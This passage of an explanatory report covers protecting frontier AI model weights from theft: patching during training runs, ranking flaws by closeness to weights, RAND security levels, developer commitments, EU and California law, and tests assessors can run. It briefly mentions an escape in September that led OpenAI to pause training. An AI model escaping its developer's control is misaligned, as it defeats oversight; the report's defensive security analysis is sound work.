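A new version can also change the numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose that a computer keeps only three digits:

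(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101

A library update that adds numbers in a different order can therefore slightly change the course of a training run. This is usually harmless, but if the model starts to learn badly a week later, the engineers can't easily tell whether the update caused it.

They have four options when somebody publishes a flaw in the middle of a run:

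| Option | Best suited to | Cost | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and update | A flaw that attackers are using and can reach | Idle GPUs, and possibly changed results | Anything an intruder did before the update |
| Backport the fix (copy only the repair into the old version) | A small repair to a framework or package | Engineers' time and testing | Mistakes in the copied code |
| Isolate the machine | A flaw with no fix yet | Blocked connections and slower work | Attacks from inside the isolated network |
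| Accept the risk until the run ends | A flaw that can only cause a crash, or that no attacker can reach | Almost nothing now | Everything, if circumstances change |

Backporting is usually the best choice for a framework. Most memory flaws in frameworks come from a missing check, and adding the check doesn't change the arithmetic. The company should record the repair in its software inventory, since the version number won't show it.

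Stopping costs less than engineers may fear. If 10,000 GPUs cost $3 an hour each (an invented price), six idle hours come to:

10,000 × 6 × $3 = $180,000

That is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days after the escape in September. Hardware failures interrupt large runs anyway, so the team can keep a tested, patched version ready and switch to it at the next restart. Arcee changed its PyTorch version mid-run just to gain speed.

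A company that accepts a risk should name the person responsible, set a date to reconsider and decide what would change its mind, such as the first report of an attack.

### Ranking five flaws

CVSS scores narrow the list very little. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* finds that 34% of disclosed flaws are rated high or critical. At this year's volume, that would mean tens of thousands of urgent patches.

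In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies a different method. Agencies now rank flaws by whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on the known exploited list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives full or partial control (CISA, 2026). Tenable lists the resulting deadlines as 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next scheduled upgrade. At one large agency, 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the upgrade. Agencies must also check some machines for an earlier break-in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline, which gives agencies a reason to isolate machines.

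A developer can borrow this method, but none of the four questions covers what the machine holds, so full control of a test machine counts the same as full control of a server with decrypted weights. CISA's list also omits many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck saw attackers on its decoy servers use 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on the list. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on the list.

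The example below adds the distance from the weights. It gives each flaw three numbers:

- **Exposure:** 3 if anyone on the internet can reach the flaw, 2 if any job or employee inside the company can, and 1 if only a few administrators can.
- **Exploitation:** 2 if attackers are using the flaw, 1 if exploit code is public, and 0 otherwise.
- **Closeness:** 3 if the machine holds decrypted weights, 2 if it holds a key or password that opens them, and 1 if it holds neither.

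Priority = (exposure + exploitation) × closeness

Only the MONAI Label flaw is real. The company and the other four flaws are invented.

| Flaw | Exposure | Exploitation | Closeness | Priority | CVSS score | Rank by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel flaw on GPU servers where staff also run jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 7.8 | 4th |
| Serving program that an ordinary request can take over | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8.8 | 3rd |
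| Login flaw on the server that stores decryption keys | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5th |
| MONAI Label on a medical team's separate network | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 | 1st |
| Distributed training library on an isolated cluster | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9.4 | 2nd |

If the company ranked the flaws by CVSS score alone, it would patch the medical server and the isolated cluster first. Meanwhile, attackers could use the kernel flaw or the serving flaw to reach the weights.

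The security company Bugcrowd gave similar advice about a real Linux flaw in 2026. It recommended giving top priority to shared machines that run AI-written code and ordinary priority to machines that serve only one customer.

The scores depend on judgement. Exploits are now so easy to produce that a reviewer might score every published fix as if exploit code were already public, which would raise the serving flaw to 12, level with the kernel flaw. If someone connected the isolated cluster to the internet, its priority would rise from 3 to 9. The formula also measures only the danger to weights, and the medical team's scans need protection too. The company should put MONAI Label behind a firewall the same day, whatever its ranking, because doing so takes only minutes.

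### Whether AI-driven discovery favours attackers or defenders

VulnCheck thinks defenders have the advantage for now. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Cisco Talos also see attacks growing more slowly than discoveries. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. More flaws also don't always mean more patching. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and a customer could install the fixes together.

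These figures may be too early to settle the question. VulnCheck's data end in June, before the MONAI Label attack, and attacks often start long after a vulnerability is published.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on the delay before users install a fix. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to wait for a maintainer to confirm the report, write a fix and release it. Poor reports lengthen the wait. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Other people can also find a flaw before it is fixed. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Many of the other finders were probably honest researchers, but an attacker can use a model to search the same code.

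Both arguments can hold for different parts of one company. A developer can search its own code for flaws before any outsider sees it, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. With third-party software, attackers can start trying to exploit unpatched systems as soon as a fix is published. A team that pins its framework version for a three-month training run and backports no fixes gives them up to three months to succeed.

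## Judging whether a developer protects its weights well enough

A developer's defences can stop criminals and still fail against an intelligence service, so an assessor first has to decide which attackers the developer should be able to resist. The usual scale, from RAND's 2024 study, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL).

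| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor logins, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Access only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
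| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate, but RAND put them in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment. A company at SL2 has no specific protection against its own staff.

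The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5. The requirement for eight independent layers may be the hardest to meet, because so many defences share the same software and hardware.

### How many attacks depend on software flaws

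RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. The table below regroups them by what the attacker mainly relies on.

| What the attack relies on | Vectors |
|---|---|
| Software flaws | 8 |
| Physical access | 7 |
| Insiders, or pressure on people and the organisation | 5 |
| Stolen credentials and other secrets | 5 |
| Suppliers | 5 |
| Wrong settings, extra copies and weaker ways in | 3 |
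| Spying on networks or equipment | 3 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 2 |

Software flaws account for about a fifth of the 38 vectors on the list, while insiders, credentials, suppliers and physical access account for 22. A few vectors could go in another row. For example, an intruder who extends stolen access often does so through a software flaw. The count also does not measure likelihood, because an unpatched server and a military takeover each count once. But CVEs mostly concern the first row, so a developer with a perfect patching record could still be exposed to most of the list. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

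RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company that needs to stop only criminals and insiders can give those eight low priority. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and disagreed most about states' stocks of zero-days and about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or radio emissions.

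The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could get into a frontier developer. They also describe a single attempt. Suppose that a state tries ten times to steal a model, that each attempt has a 5% chance, and that the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year across all their targets. A developer that would probably defeat any single operation could therefore still lose its weights within a few years.

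### Protecting the methods as well as the weights

A thief can also steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to techniques and design knowledge. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five further levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker.

Six of the 44 vectors are new, including eavesdropping on an office, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of an employee in conversation. An employee can describe some of the most valuable ideas in a few sentences. The new list also drops some of the earlier 38 vectors, such as password guessing, and adds or divides others, so the six new vectors alone do not explain the increase. Human spying, surveillance and physical access make up 25 of the 44 vectors, compared with 15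 of the 38 in the earlier list.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge they need. It starts as an informal habit at ISL2. By ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

A developer can protect its weights and its methods at different security levels, but the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A thief needs data and engineers as well as computing power to use a stolen training method, but can apply it to every later model.

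The experts in this study judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and compromised software packages. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so an assessor should check for such mistakes before considering espionage.

### What developers promise

The developers' public documents differ in whether they name an attacker at all.

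| Developer | Attacker or level named | What triggers the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-state attackers, except sophisticated insiders; about SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry | Models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | No RAND level | "High" capability before release; "Critical" capability during development |
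| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | SL2 to SL4 | Thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research |
| Meta (2025 framework) | None | "High" or "critical" risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. For models that could substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone.

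Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. SL3 includes insiders. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. That argument overlooks the possibility that a thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA and miqu.

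Anthropic weakened a second promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version promises a delay only in narrower cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the result as "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

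On the other hand, Anthropic now publishes more information that outsiders can check. It promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months and publishes dated goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 July 2027 for completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres to this work. It estimates that automated AI research, which it regards as the most demanding threat, could arrive before July 2027.

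A developer can also postpone its goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company moved the first phase of its isolated-network project from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. Earlier in the year, among other projects, it considered but did not select a trial in which all work with its models, even internal research, would use an interface instead of the raw weights. RAND asks for something similar at SL3, and the company may be doing part of this work elsewhere.

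OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models with High capability before release, and for models with Critical capability during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but the framework did not yet specify which controls Critical capability would trigger.

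That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said it would extend its monitoring to Astra and planned to give outside testers a list of recommended security controls. These measures are stronger than the 2025 text required, but the company worked some of them out after it needed them. OpenAI promised to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier release (OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version), but findings about what a model can do don't show how well the company guards it.

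Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan recommended only SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Security at that level would not be expected to stop a crime syndicate or an insider. The plan also recommended SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research, so Google's position was stricter than this example suggests. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promised protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so an assessor could hardly ever show that Meta had broken the promise.

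### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply.

Under the code, a company must state which attackers its security should stop, and these must include outside criminals and insiders. The company must also keep a register of every place it stores unreleased weights, encrypt those weights and arrange independent security reviews. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that does not sign must still meet the act's requirement some other way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses the code's four categories of risk and has a section on security.

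California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. They must follow their own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

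If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, a company that follows the EU code has to report the theft within five days of learning of it. California's SB 53 would not require a report on that ground, because it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would treat the theft or malicious alteration of weights as an incident in itself. That rule is better because a warning to other developers comes too late once a stolen model has injured someone.

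### The evidence to ask for

Policies and laws describe what a developer intends to do. An assessor with access to the company can check much of it with small tests, preferably on machines and records the assessor chooses.

| Class of flaw | Control | Evidence to ask for | Sign that the control exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks in frameworks | Fixes copied into private forks | The code change for three recent advisories | The team can show only a version number |
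| Code in model files | safetensors, or weights_only forced on | The allowlist, and a harmless test file that the loader should refuse | Scripts that turn the restriction off |
| Malicious outside models | Quarantine and testing | Intake records for models found on researchers' machines | Models with no record |
| Hijacked packages | Internal mirror, hashes, waiting period | An attempt to install a package straight from PyPI | The mirror copies every new release at once |
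| Altered checkpoints | Signing, and verification at every load | A test checkpoint with one changed byte, which should fail to load | Engineers skip the check to save time |
| Open internal ports | Separate network and authentication | A scan from an ordinary office computer | Only a network diagram |
| Sandbox escapes | Untrusted code on hosts without weights | A list of the logins, software and staff that the barriers share | One administrator can turn off every barrier |
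| Faults in GPU memory | Error correction, and no sharing with untrusted users | An inventory of cards and their error logs | Nobody reviews the logs |
| Misused access | Few authorised people, approval by two of them | Every account that can decrypt weights, and examples of refused requests | Emergency accounts that bypass approval |
| Unnoticed copying | A cap on total outgoing traffic | An attempt to send out a dummy file as large as the weights | An alert to which nobody responds |
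| Late patches | Deadlines based on closeness to the weights | Dates for the last ten urgent fixes | Exceptions with no end date |

The dummy file is probably the most informative of these tests because it checks the traffic cap, the monitoring and the staff together. RAND's SL4 includes similar attempts to take out weights. For SL3, RAND asks for a well-funded outside team that can see the design and code and can also act as an insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* web page lists controls the company planned in October 2024, including fake model weights as bait for intruders. An assessor can ask when somebody last touched the bait and how long the security team took to notice.

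Most outsiders cannot run such tests, so they have to rely on somebody who can. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. At least one reviewer then sees each section with only legally necessary redactions. The policy calls for reviewers with experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not specifically for security experts, so a reviewer may be unable to tell a good traffic cap from a poor one. The policy also calls for an outside check roughly once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer's background and any tests the reviewer ran therefore matter as well as the verdict.

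### Could any developer keep its weights from a leading state?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Others thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

Pessimists can point to RAND's list of breached organisations. It includes US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which had all invested heavily in security. A state attacker can also reuse flaws and spying equipment it acquired for earlier operations. Some critics add that companies would never accept the isolation SL5 requires and would adopt something weaker under the same name.

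Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues for a government-led programme lasting two to three years. It would first build small, highly secure data centres that run models but don't train them from scratch, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. Government teams would attack these systems every quarter using zero-days, break-ins and false identities. Nevo accepts that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the strongest states. He wants the tools ready in case the country needs them, whether or not companies adopt them straight away. He does not expect companies to pay for this themselves, because others would bear most of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind its competitors.

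The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Under RAND's SL5, weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND says that protecting models that serve the public at this level needs further research. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is also designed mainly for internal use. The pessimists are probably right for now about models that answer millions of customers. Theft would be far harder if only a few hundred researchers used the model inside one guarded building, though nobody has yet built such a site and let a state-level team attack it.

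The disagreement is also about what counts as success. A defence with a one-in-five chance of failing within two years is poor protection for a secret that must last decades, but it may be very valuable for a model that will be out of date in a year.

### Research speed and open models

Strong protection slows research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that slow it. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface to the weights would ease the conflict between protection and research.

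The burden rises steeply if a company also protects its methods. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden, and staff start to notice the restrictions at ISL3. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers and limits foreign travel, while ISL5 bans remote work on the protected methods and includes living quarters on site. The experts mostly agreed that these measures were protective and expensive, but disagreed about whether a company's secrets justified them. Anthropic intends to measure part of this burden with its prototype environments, but has published no figures.

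Whether the cost is worthwhile depends partly on how soon anyone could download a similar model for free. Recent estimates put the best open models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is nine months, a thief who takes a model two months after its release gains a seven-month lead over people who wait. Taking the model six months before its release would give the thief a 15-month lead.

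RAND accepts a version of this argument, since it sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anybody can download. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available. This reasoning is sensible for old models but weaker for the newest ones. A new ability to find software flaws or design weapons may be most dangerous in the months before open models catch up, because defenders have not yet prepared for it. Unreleased models can be further ahead of open ones than the published estimates suggest.

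A developer can therefore relax the protection of older weights against theft as open models catch up, and spend the effort on models it has not released. It should keep checking that nobody has altered any model people still use, because the existence of a free alternative does not protect customers who are using an altered closed model.
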